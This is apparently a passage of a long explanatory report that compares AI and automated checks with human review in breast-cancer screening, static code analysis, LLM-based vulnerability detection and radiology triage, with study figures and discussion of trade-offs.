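| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
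| Cancers found only by this strategy | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%. Recalls rose by 14.8%, well beyond the trial's limit of a 5% increase. Roughly 220 more women were recalled, and 30 more cancers were found. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the extra recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones. A programme with arbitration might have had fewer extra recalls.

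The unread exams included 11 cancers that standard reading found, about one in every 1,800 exams. Nine were among the roughly 9,100 tomosynthesis exams that the software cleared, and two were among the roughly 10,800 ordinary mammograms. The known cancers were therefore several times more common in the tomosynthesis exams, although the numbers are very small. Ten of the 11 had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists, which suggests that they were hard to see.

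*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, compares the 11 cancers that the software cleared with 54 that radiologists missed without AI. But the AI strategy missed 24 cancers in total, because radiologists also cleared 13 that the software had passed on to them. The like-for-like comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

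AITIC's strategy is flag-only triage, so it could find only the cancers that the software passed on to radiologists. The software passed on 241 of the 252 known cancers (96%), compared with 50% of errors in the code-scanner example. Radiologists using the software recalled 228 of those 241, so the strategy found 90% of the known cancers, compared with 79% for standard reading.

Nobody knows how many cancers both strategies missed, so all of these percentages are too high. The paired design also can't measure the effect on interval cancers. Women whom either strategy flagged had further tests, so a cancer that appeared later would be one that both had missed, and it would count equally against each. MASAI could compare interval cancers because its two groups received different care, but it left no exams unread, so it can't show the effect of doing so.

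ScreenPoint Medical states that Transpara's US clearance and European certificate do not cover using it to rule out exams without a human reader, so AITIC's strategy remains experimental for now.

### AI as the second reader in the NHS

Warren and colleagues studied a simpler substitution, in which software replaces the second reader on every exam it can process. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres to compare two arrangements. One combined the original decisions of both human readers, and the other combined the first reader's decision with that of a Google AI system. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that each arrangement would have sent to arbitration. Several of the paper's authors work for Google, though public research money funded the study.

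After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% when AI replaced one of the two human readers and 48.0% when both were human. Specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without it. On both measures, reading with AI met the study's test for being no worse, with a margin of five percentage points. Sensitivity looks low because the study counted cancers found over 39 months, including those diagnosed between screenings and those found at the next round, three years later. Many of these later cancers may not have been visible on the first mammogram. Among cancers the programme had originally found at screening, reading with AI caught 92.3%.

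The number of readings fell by 46% rather than 50% because the software couldn't process 8.7% of the exams, such as those of women with breast implants, and these would still need two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the one that arbitrated every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44% at the two centres if an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. On that assumption, however, their published counts imply a reduction of only about a third at each centre.

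Arbitration removed most of the advantage that AI appeared to have in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the first reader and the software together flagged 32.4% of the later interval cancers and 34.0% of the cancers found at the next round, compared with 15.4% and 12.8% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 8.1% with AI, and 5.9% and 5.5% without it.

The arbitrators overruled the software's flags for 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed between screening rounds or at the next round. They also correctly overruled its flags for 2,307 women without cancer. Accepting all of these flags would have led to about 25 unnecessary recalls for each additional cancer found, compared with about four under the arrangement as tested.

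The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those, the software was right for the wrong reason, because it had marked only the wrong place. In another 24 it had marked only the cancer, and those look more like real lost opportunities. The software also didn't use earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators had for three-quarters of the 93 women. An abnormality that hasn't changed in three years is usually less worrying.

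In GEMINI, another British study, the software added a check to the usual human reading instead of replacing part of it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the software flagged 1,345 cases for an additional look. Senior readers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers. That is a small number for 1,345 flags, but the extra work was fairly light, since about 90% of the additional looks took no longer than a routine reading.

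### Why the second reading is easier to replace

The worked example in the last section assumed that a person catches 90% of errors and a tool catches 60%. These studies show no gap that large, partly because the software is good and partly because it replaces a second reading. Another specialist has already assessed the image, so the second reading is worth only what it adds to the first.

The NHS figures suggest that software can help detect more cancers than a second human reader can. Before arbitration, two people flagged 55.7% of all the cancers that appeared within 39 months, while a person and the software together flagged 65.4%. The person and software also flagged more healthy women, 11.8% against 8.7%, so somebody had to sort through more false alarms.

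That is good evidence against assuming that a cheaper check must be less accurate, but weaker evidence for removing people altogether. In MASAI, a radiologist might still notice a cancer that the software had scored low. Under AITIC's strategy nobody would, and MASAI, which has the strongest evidence on interval cancers, didn't test that arrangement. Gommers also says in ecancer's report that the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each exam.

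The labour that AI can save is also limited. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculates that reading 247,122 exams in Norway in 2024 took 6.5 person-years, about 9% of the working time of the radiologists involved. Halving that would free about three full-time posts nationwide, though the time saved may matter a great deal to a small centre with a backlog.

### Which reader the software replaces

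A study from the Region of Southern Denmark shows that two human readers are not interchangeable. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, used the original decisions on 249,402 mammograms to simulate three arrangements, each of which would have cut the number of readings by about half.

| | Change in sensitivity | Change in share of exams going to arbitration |
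|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the first reader | No clear difference | +0.99 points |
| AI replaces the second reader | –1.58 points | +1.22 points |
| AI decides low- and high-risk exams, two people read the rest | +1.33 points | –0.88 points |

With software replacing the second reader, the programme detected about 30 fewer cancers, out of 2,033 in the sample. Its second readers were more experienced and more accurate than its first readers, so the software replaced the stronger reader in each pair. A manager who looked only at the radiologists' average accuracy would have missed this. The accuracy the software must match depends on how the rota assigns readers, and a programme could avoid the loss by keeping its stronger readers on every exam.

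The third arrangement looks best, but the simulation probably overstates its performance. The software recalls high-risk women by itself, and Elhakim and colleagues count a recall as a success if the woman later developed cancer, though they acknowledge that no doctor verified what the recall would have found. Further tests might have found nothing if they had concentrated on the wrong part of the breast. In the NHS study, Google's system flagged 27% of interval cancers, but only 16% when Warren and colleagues required it to mark the right place. Elhakim and colleagues also chose their cut-off scores using the same mammograms on which they measured the results, which tends to make software look better than it will on new ones.

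Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies with about 1.03 million exams. AI-supported reading found about as many cancers as the usual reading (ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Recalls didn't change overall, but they fell by 11% when software was used to set how many people, if any, read each exam.

When software replaced one of two readers, arbitration fell by 21% in one Swedish study but roughly quadrupled in an Australian simulation. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that replacing a reader may simply move work to arbitration, whereas triage tends to reduce the total workload. The software's licence fee is therefore only part of its cost. A threshold that produces many disagreements can use up much of the saving, because the most senior readers have to spend time resolving them.

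The agreement on detection is weaker evidence than a million exams would suggest. Researchers set the thresholds in the triage studies to preserve the programme's earlier detection rate, so a ratio close to one partly reflects the design. Only two of the 13 studies were prospective trials or evaluations, and only seven checked a cancer registry for women with clear results. The other six would not have counted cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

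### Other software, other clinics and later years

MASAI and AITIC both used version 1.7 of Transpara. A later version may behave differently, even if it is better on average. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of one commercial model gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version, but it did no better on interval cancers. If a clinic installs an update and keeps its old threshold, it is in effect using a check that has not been tested in a trial.

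The AI's accuracy also depends on which mammography machine took the images. Siemens made about 16% of the machines in the NHS programme, but its machines supplied only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's system. On Siemens images, sensitivity with AI was 5.7 percentage points lower than with two human readers, although this rests on only 35 cancers. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that setting a separate threshold for each device helped, but at least twice as many cases as usual still went to a consensus meeting. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's system on new exams at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect care, and found that the data had shifted enough to require new thresholds.

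Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, estimated how much the software's performance might vary in a new setting. Their measure was the chance that the software scores an exam with cancer higher than one without. The average across 14 studies was 89%, but they expect a new study's result to fall between 73% and 96%. They conclude that a programme has to validate the software locally before using it.

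The radiologists in the trials may not be typical. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, all worked in one country, and knew researchers would count the cancers they missed. The NHS arbitrators knew their decisions wouldn't affect any patient. Neither study can show how carefully a radiologist will read low-risk exams after five years of software that is nearly always right. MASAI covered only one screening round, and AJMC (2026) lists possible changes in AI's influence over time among its limitations.

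No trial has yet shown an effect on deaths from breast cancer. MASAI's 106,000 women had only 175 interval cancers, and many of the women with those cancers will survive, so detecting a difference in deaths would take a much larger or longer study. Such a study may become harder to run. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, which leaves fewer places where standard double reading can serve as the comparison.

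## Tests of static analysis tools on known software defects

Most tests of automated checks on code with known bugs use static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. The code scanner in the earlier examples is one.

### What a rule can and cannot catch

Suppose a program looks up a customer by email address and then prints the customer's name. If no customer has that address, the lookup returns null, a value that refers to nothing, and the program crashes when it tries to read the name. A static analysis tool can catch this defect with a simple rule. It follows each path the program could take after the lookup and issues a warning if any path reads the name without first checking for null.

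The rule can produce false alarms and miss real defects. If the program only looks up customers it has just created, the lookup never returns null and the warning is a false alarm. If the lookup function comes from another company's library, the tool may have no record that the function can return null, so it gives no warning.

A static analysis tool's general rules don't help when valid code does the wrong thing. If a shop offers a discount on orders over $100 but its program gives the discount to orders under $100, every line is valid and nothing crashes. To catch the mistake, the tool would need a description of the shop's policy. *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (2023) gives a real example from a mathematics library, which sometimes miscalculated the rank of a matrix because it put columns in the wrong order. Of 30 missed bugs that the researchers examined,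 19 depended on the program's subject matter in this way.

Static analysis tools miss some bugs only because nobody has written a rule for them. Mehrpour and LaToza (2022) restated defects found in manual code reviews as rules. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) reports that such rules might catch as many as three-quarters of bugs, far more than current tools do. The shop could write a rule about its own discounts, but somebody would have to think of the mistake first.

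### How many known bugs the tools find

In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel ran three widely used tools on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. Together, the tools found 27 bugs, or 4.5%. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) tested one of the three, SpotBugs, on bugs confined to a single statement, and SpotBugs found about 12% of them. The researchers switched on every warning, which produced more than 200 million warnings, and they counted any warning on the right line, whatever it was about. Some of the 12% may therefore be coincidental matches.

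Tools that look for security holes in C programs have done better. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, tested six tools on 192 real vulnerabilities. The best one, a commercial product, missed 47% when any warning in an affected function counted as a success, and 80% when it had to flag every affected function and name the right class of weakness. The best combinations of tools missed 30% and 69% on the same two criteria.

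Under the looser scoring, the best combination of tools found 34 more vulnerabilities than the commercial tool alone, but it also flagged another 15% of all the functions in the test. Reviewers would have to check roughly 240 extra functions for each extra vulnerability. By a rough calculation, flagging the same number of extra functions at random would have found about half as many extra vulnerabilities.

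These tools look much stronger on artificial bugs, which are usually small changes to a single instruction. Meta's Infer, one of the six tools, detects on average 79% of the flaws in a standard artificial set. Tools can also fail to finish analysing real programs. CodeQL, an analyser now owned by GitHub, produced no results for one group of programs after more than two weeks, so Lipp and colleagues counted all 59 vulnerabilities in that group as missed.

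Known bugs are a biased sample, which could make the tools look worse or better than they are. A programmer who runs a tool while writing code will fix many of the problems it flags before anyone records a bug, so those successes never enter the data. But bugs that nobody has found are also missing, and tools may be especially bad at finding those. The 4.5% figure therefore covers only bugs that got past a project's usual checks and were later noticed. It doesn't measure the share of all programming mistakes that the tools catch.

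### Comparisons with human reviewers

In *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2005), Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues ran three bug-finding tools on five Java programs, four of them from the phone company O2 Germany. Experienced developers helped check every warning, and about two-thirds were false alarms. The researchers also tested all five programs and held a human review of one.

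| Effect of the defect | Tools (five programs) | Human review (one program) | Tests (five programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program crashes | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Wrong result | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Poor error handling | 40 | 0 | 7 |
| Poor structure, possibly slow | 32 | 14 | 0 |
| Harder to maintain | 501 | 112 | 0 |
| Total | 585 | 152 | 32 |

A simple count of defects can be misleading. The tools found 76% of the total, but most of their finds were minor, such as unused variables. They found 12 defects that caused crashes or wrong results in about 123,000 lines of code. The reviewers found 26 such defects in a program of just over 3,000 lines, although they hadn't prepared for the meeting. The size of the gap is uncertain because this was a single informal review of one fairly new program.

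In that program, the tools found only types of defect that the reviewers also found, but they were sometimes more thorough, finding seven unused variables where the reviewers noticed one. It therefore makes sense to run a tool before a review, so that reviewers don't spend time on checks the tool does better.

In *A Study of Static Analysis for Fault Detection in Software*, an early version of a paper published in 2006, Zheng, Williams and colleagues (2005) compared costs at Nortel, a maker of telephone equipment. In two releases of one product, finding a fault with the tools cost 72% and 61% as much as finding one by human inspection. Some tools raised as many as 50 false alarms for each real fault, so Nortel paid people by the line of code to screen them out. The calculation includes their pay, but the draft leaves open whether to add the cost of using the tools.

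The tools and the inspectors also found different kinds of faults. The table shows how common each type was among the faults the tools found, the faults the inspectors found, and the failures customers reported.

| Type of fault | Tools | Inspections | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, such as a value never set | 72% | 4% | 0% |
| Checking, such as a missing test of an input | 28% | 21% | 0% |
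| Algorithm | 0% | 36% | 30% |
| Function, such as a missing feature | 0% | 1% | 70% |
| Documentation | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Other | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Possible uses of a null pointer alone made up 46% of one tool's findings. The tools found none of the algorithm faults that made up over a third of the inspectors' findings, so a lower cost per fault is not a reason to drop inspections. The customer figures are weaker evidence that the tools detected the wrong kinds of fault, because the tools had already checked the product and many assignment faults had been removed before customers used it. The researchers also classed most customer failures as function faults because the records didn't include a cause.

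Nortel's quality figures give some support to keeping inspectors. A product that used tools but had no inspections had 84% more failures per changed line of code than a release of another product that had inspections but no tools. Two products that were inspected before they were checked with tools had 68% and 75% fewer failures per changed line than that release, but a release that was checked with tools before it was inspected had 25% more. Inspectors may have read less carefully when they knew that a tool had already checked the code, but the products and releases also differed in many other ways. Neither Zheng nor Wagner measured whether people reviewed less after the tools were introduced. Measuring that requires records from organisations that use the tools every day.

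A cheap tool may not pay for itself. Wimmer, Schwalb and their co-authors (2008) estimated that two Java tools would pay for themselves by catching only three or four bugs that would otherwise have reached users. In two industrial case studies, they found no such bugs that the tools could have detected.

### Language models on known vulnerabilities

Since 2025, researchers have compared these tools with language models. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 110 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs as part of a larger test. The table includes two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and three tools that apply fixed rules.

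| Tool | Vulnerabilities found, out of 110 | Warnings | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 | 163 | 40% |
| Claude Code | 65 | 244 | 27% |
| CodeQL | 15 | 1,131 | 1% |
| Semgrep | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | 23 | 0% |

The agents found more than four times as many vulnerabilities as CodeQL, with far fewer false alarms. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the vulnerabilities came from public collections and the fixes could have been in the models' training data. More specialised systems built around language models did badly. One found two of the 110 vulnerabilities and another found none.

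Many of the misses came from a lack of local knowledge, as with the customer lookup, where the tool had no record that the result could be null. In another case, a function reserved memory by calling `nlmsg_new` and returned without releasing it. The file had more than 17,000 lines, and neither agent identified `nlmsg_new` as a function that reserves memory. When Li and colleagues supplied a full list of such functions for 50 bugs of this kind, CodeQL found 28 instead of 3, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40. An organisation that knows its own code well could therefore considerably raise a cheap tool's detection rate by writing such a list.

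Li and colleagues sampled warnings that the tools gave on 24 projects in current use, and roughly nine in ten were false. The share of false warnings varied widely between tools, and the lowest was 9% for C and C++ and 32% for Java. Codex did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample. This could have biased the results, because Codex was also one of the tools tested. Among the specialised systems, one run cost $1,248 for a single project, and another took more than three days.

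Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, set a harder task. They gave 27 models a whole code repository and a general description of a type of weakness, and asked which files contained it. They then gave the models the same repository after programmers had fixed the weakness, so the correct answer was that no file contained it. They also tested four fixed-rule tools on the same 500 vulnerabilities.

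| Tool | Average share of the right files found | Fixed repositories in which it still flagged a file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 22% | 72% |
| Semgrep | 16% | 9% |
| CodeQL | 3% | 1% |

GPT-5.5 was the best model overall at finding the files, but it usually reported a problem even when the known one had been fixed. Some of those reports may have been right, since the repository could contain another flaw of the same type. The test allowed each model only 15 commands to search a repository. At about 28 cents a search, an organisation could afford to let GPT-5.5 search for much longer.

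Fixed-rule tools miss most known vulnerabilities. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) cites a 2025 test on Python code in which CodeQL found 10.8%, Bandit 5.3% and PySA none. The best agents find more, around 60% in the test by Li and colleagues, but they also raise many false alarms. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so agents probably find more now.

One way to reduce the false alarms is to have a language model sort the warnings from a fixed-rule tool. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that this removes most false alarms but can also discard real vulnerabilities. This is flag-only triage done by a model instead of a person, so it can't recover anything the first tool missed. *AnyPoC* (2026) instead proposes generating a test that triggers each suspected bug, because a crash is harder for a developer to dismiss than a warning.

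### Why tools are tuned to miss things

For years, many developers who had static analysis tools didn't use them. Johnson and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers and found that false alarms and poorly presented warnings were among the main reasons. A developer who has to read hundreds of warnings to find a few real bugs may reasonably decide that finding them isn't worth the time.

Toolmakers responded by accepting more missed errors. According to AcaWiki's summary of *A few billion lines of code later*, a paper by the developers of the commercial tool Coverity, researchers around 2000 still argued over whether a tool should be allowed to miss errors. Allowing missed errors later became close to standard in commercial products.

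Google's engineers wrote in 2018 that a check shown during code review should have an "effective" false-alarm rate below 10%. They count a warning as an effective false alarm if the developer who sees it does nothing about it, even if the warning is correct. This rate measures whether developers tolerate a check, which isn't quite the same as whether the check is accurate. Google's figure is a share of warnings, whereas the false-alarm rates in the earlier examples were shares of sound items.

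Facebook found that timing mattered as much as accuracy. Its engineers fixed none of the bugs they received in a list outside their normal work, but they fixed about 70% when warnings appeared as comments on a code change under review. Facebook also sends security warnings to an on-call specialist, who can decide which to raise with the code's author. A specialist whose job is to read warnings can tolerate more false alarms than a programmer trying to finish a feature.

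A limit on false alarms can remove a lot of useful detection. The scanner from the first example finds 25 of the 50 errors in 1,000 changes and raises 95 false alarms. Suppose that it consists of three detectors, that each missed error costs $1,000, and that each false alarm costs $50 to sort out.

| Detector | Errors found | False alarms | Share of warnings that are false | Harm prevented | Cost of false alarms |
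|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9% | $10,000 | $50 |
| B | 8 | 14 | 64% | $8,000 | $700 |
| C | 7 | 80 | 92% | $7,000 | $4,000 |

All three detectors are worth running if developers deal with every warning. Under a 10% limit, only detector A can run, and the scanner's detection rate falls from 50% to 20%. The limit saves $4,700 in handling false alarms and lets through $15,000 of harm. But if four in five warnings are wrong, developers may stop reading them, and the scanner would then prevent no harm. Running all three detectors is better than running A alone only if developers would still deal with at least about half of the warnings.

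A tool that developers will tolerate is therefore likely to detect only some defects, and its makers accepted many of the misses deliberately. Those misses matter less while a person still reads every change. Dropping detectors B and C lets through 15 more errors per 1,000 changes if nobody else reads them, but only three more if a colleague catches 80% of whatever the scanner misses. An organisation that stops human review but keeps the old false-alarm limit is using settings that made sense only with a reviewer.

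## Radiology software in routine hospital use

Clinical trials and tests on known errors measure how well a check works under controlled conditions. Hospitals have used radiology software in ordinary practice since the late 1990s, and the results have sometimes been worse than early studies suggested.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammograms in 1998. CAD marked suspicious spots on the image, and a radiologist decided whether they mattered. CAD is a much older technology than the AI in the recent Swedish and Spanish trials.

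In 2001, American radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people, began paying more for mammograms read with CAD. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, it did so because low fees had caused a shortage of radiologists for mammography. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and it came to cost more than $400 million a year.

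Two large studies compared mammograms read with and without CAD. Fenton and colleagues (2007) used records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. Lehman and colleagues (2015) used 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. The table gives Fenton's figures for the seven centres that introduced CAD.

| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
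|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

After adopting computer-aided detection (CAD), radiologists at the seven centres in Fenton's study recalled about 31 more women per 1,000 and biopsies rose by a fifth, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. Sensitivity rose, but this could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD. In a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, NEJM Clinician reports, specificity fell by only half a percentage point at centres that adopted CAD, and sensitivity didn't change.

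Lehman and colleagues found that computer-aided detection (CAD) did not improve any measure of accuracy. Among the 107 radiologists who read exams both with and without CAD, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it, although the confidence interval runs from roughly a quarter as high to almost no difference. These radiologists typically used CAD for more than 90% of their exams, so the few they read without it may have been unusual.

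CADET II, a British randomized trial of 31,057 women, had a more encouraging result. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that one reader using CAD found about as many cancers as two readers working without it.

The American studies compared one reader with CAD to one reader without it, whereas CADET II tested whether CAD could replace a second reader. The results are still hard to reconcile, because two readers detect more small cancers than one, and software that adds nothing to a single reader shouldn't be able to replace the second. Radiologists in a trial may pay more attention to the software's marks than radiologists do in routine practice. The studies also differed in their readers, software and equipment.

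None of this shows how accurate current software is. In the Radiological Society of North America article *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, the radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald say that modern systems are better than computer-aided detection (CAD) but that hospitals should avoid repeating the mistakes made with it. CAD was being used on most American mammograms before anyone had good evidence of how it performed in routine use.

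### Moving urgent scans up the queue

In worklist triage, software looks for an urgent condition, such as bleeding in the brain or a blood clot in the lung, and moves suspected cases to the front of a radiologist's queue. Radiologists still read every scan, so they see the cases the software misses, but later than if it had flagged them.

Suppose ten head scans are waiting for one radiologist, who takes ten minutes to read each. The fourth and eighth show bleeding. The software correctly flags the eighth, wrongly flags the sixth and misses the fourth. The radiologist reads the sixth scan, then the eighth, then the rest in their original order. The eighth patient waits 10 minutes instead of 70, but the fourth waits 50 minutes instead of 30. The average wait is still 45 minutes, because the software hasn't made the radiologist any faster.

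*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) models a queue that new scans keep joining. The table applies its simplest model to a single radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and interrupts other work to read flagged scans. It assumes that 10% of scans show bleeding, and that the software flags 95% of those and 11% of the others. Each scan again takes ten minutes on average.

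| | Average wait without software | Average wait with software |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding that the software flags | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Bleeding that the software misses | 40 minutes | 49 minutes |
| No bleeding | 40 minutes | 44 minutes |
| All scans | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

Out of 1,000 patients, 95 with bleeding wait 38 minutes less and five wait nine minutes longer. This trade-off is very good if bleeding is the only urgent condition in the queue. Thompson and colleagues conclude that triage saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments, but missed cases are also delayed the most there. If the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, flagged patients still wait about two minutes, while patients whose bleeding the software misses wait 235 minutes instead of 190.

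Some of the patients without bleeding may have another urgent condition. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, also at the FDA, extended the model to several conditions and several tools in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025). In one simulation, hospitals had software for blocked brain arteries and subdural bleeding, but not for subarachnoid bleeding. Patients with the first two conditions waited less, but those with subarachnoid bleeding waited much longer. An evaluation of only the two targeted conditions would have missed this harm.

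False alarms can unexpectedly change which patients benefit. As Mastrianni and colleagues made the subdural tool flag more scans, it eventually helped patients with subarachnoid bleeding by mistakenly moving them forward in the queue. Making the artery tool flag more scans only delayed those patients further, because that tool examined a different type of scan.

The FDA has cleared more than 87 triage devices, but Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that measured the delay for patients whom the software moves back in the queue. They also had no hospital data on this delay, because collecting the data would require identifying every condition in a department's queue and recording when each scan arrived and when someone opened it.

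### Turnaround times in hospitals

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the FDA and the University of Chicago, compared reporting times at one hospital before and after it introduced AI triage for lung clots. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with clots fell from 69 minutes to 47. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 45 minutes to 42, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger drop during working hours is roughly what the queueing model predicts, since scans arrived about 50% faster then.

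The hospital data have some weaknesses. The researchers discarded 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the records showed the report finished before the scan. The period with AI also began around December 2019, so it overlaps almost entirely with the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed hospital work in many other ways.

Other hospitals have had mixed results with the same kind of software. Thompson and colleagues list one study that found a saving of 12 minutes and two that found no clear change. The results vary even more for clots found on scans ordered for another reason. One hospital's median reporting time for these fell from more than five days to about two and a half hours, while another found no significant change.

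Part of the variation may come from how the software alerts radiologists. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies in which software that reordered the queue cut turnaround times by 44%, compared with 8% for software that only displayed a notification. In AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a conference report on 484 emergency patients with serious lung clots, software that used pop-up messages improved neither efficiency nor outcomes.

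*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger time savings from a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual order. Four weeks later, they reread the same X-rays with software that sorted the queue and drafted the reports. The median time to write a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and average turnaround from 876 minutes to 82.

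The turnaround figures are hard to interpret. Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of a reading session, not from when the patient had the X-ray, and they warn against treating it as the patient's waiting time. Turnaround also fell by 89% for X-rays that the software classed as normal, although triage alone would have delayed those. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than triage, such as faster report writing.

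For X-rays classed as normal, the median reporting time fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. The radiologists may have been typing less or looking less carefully, but the study didn't measure diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show which. They weren't simply accepting the software's drafts, since they removed at least one of its findings in 47% of cases, but they added a missed finding in only 3%.

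Software can also slow radiologists down. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a hospital where radiologists took more than a minute longer to read head scans when the software had wrongly flagged bleeding. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, similarly says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software can add time because somebody has to work out which of its detections are real.

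### The Capital Region of Denmark

The breast-screening programme in the Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, has used AI since November 2021 to choose between single and double reading. Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, describes the procedure in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*. The software is Transpara, which MASAI and AITIC also used. When it gives a mammogram a low risk score, it counts as the first reader and one radiologist acts as the second. Two radiologists read the other mammograms with the software's help. If the readers disagree, a radiologist always makes the final decision.

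Before introducing the software, the region's researchers tested it on 114,421 past exams. If it had replaced the radiologists entirely, at a setting that matched their sensitivity, false alarms would have risen from 2,107 to 5,825. The follow-up examination for each false alarm takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings.

The region then compared screening before the change with roughly the first 11 months after it.

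| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers found | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Share of cancers found that were invasive | 85% | 80% |

About two-thirds of mammograms had only one human reader, so the number of readings fell by a third. The programme also found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. But women were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and the periods differed in other ways.

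The apparent improvement in the recall rate depends heavily on the baseline. The rate fell from 3.09% in the year before AI to 2.46% afterwards, but it was 2.5% in the previous screening round. The year before AI was unusually bad, so recalls might have fallen without the software.

Women in the AI period also seem to have gone longer since their previous screening, judging by the confidence intervals in Vejborg's breakdown. Longer gaps give cancers more time to grow, which makes them easier to find. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise in detection, because detection also rose from 0.64% to 0.96% among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years.

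A higher detection rate also doesn't show that the programme missed fewer cancers. RSNA notes that the researchers followed women for only 180 days, which is too short to count misses properly. More of the cancers found with AI were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread beyond the milk ducts and might never have caused harm. In 2026, Vejborg still listed results on interval cancers as coming next.

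In the Danish data, the software had classed 53,438 mammograms as low risk by the end of 2022. The radiologists who still read these mammograms recalled 215 of the women and found 14 cancers, or about one for every 3,800 mammograms. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's last exam, and the software had no earlier images for comparison. If a reading takes one minute, the radiologists spent about 64 hours for each cancer they found.

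### Whether radiologists had less work

Fewer readings don't necessarily mean fewer radiologists, and the Danish study measured readings but not jobs. Andreas Lauritzen, who led the study, told RSNA that the software frees radiologists to concentrate on high-risk screenings and on diagnosing the women they recall.

Judging by Norway's figures, replacing a reader would have little effect on employment. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, 95 radiologists filled 70.7 full-time posts at the country's 16 breast centres in 2024. Replacing one of the two readers could save about three posts, spread across all of these centres. Even the largest would save only about a third of a post, so no centre could cut a full-time job from this change alone.

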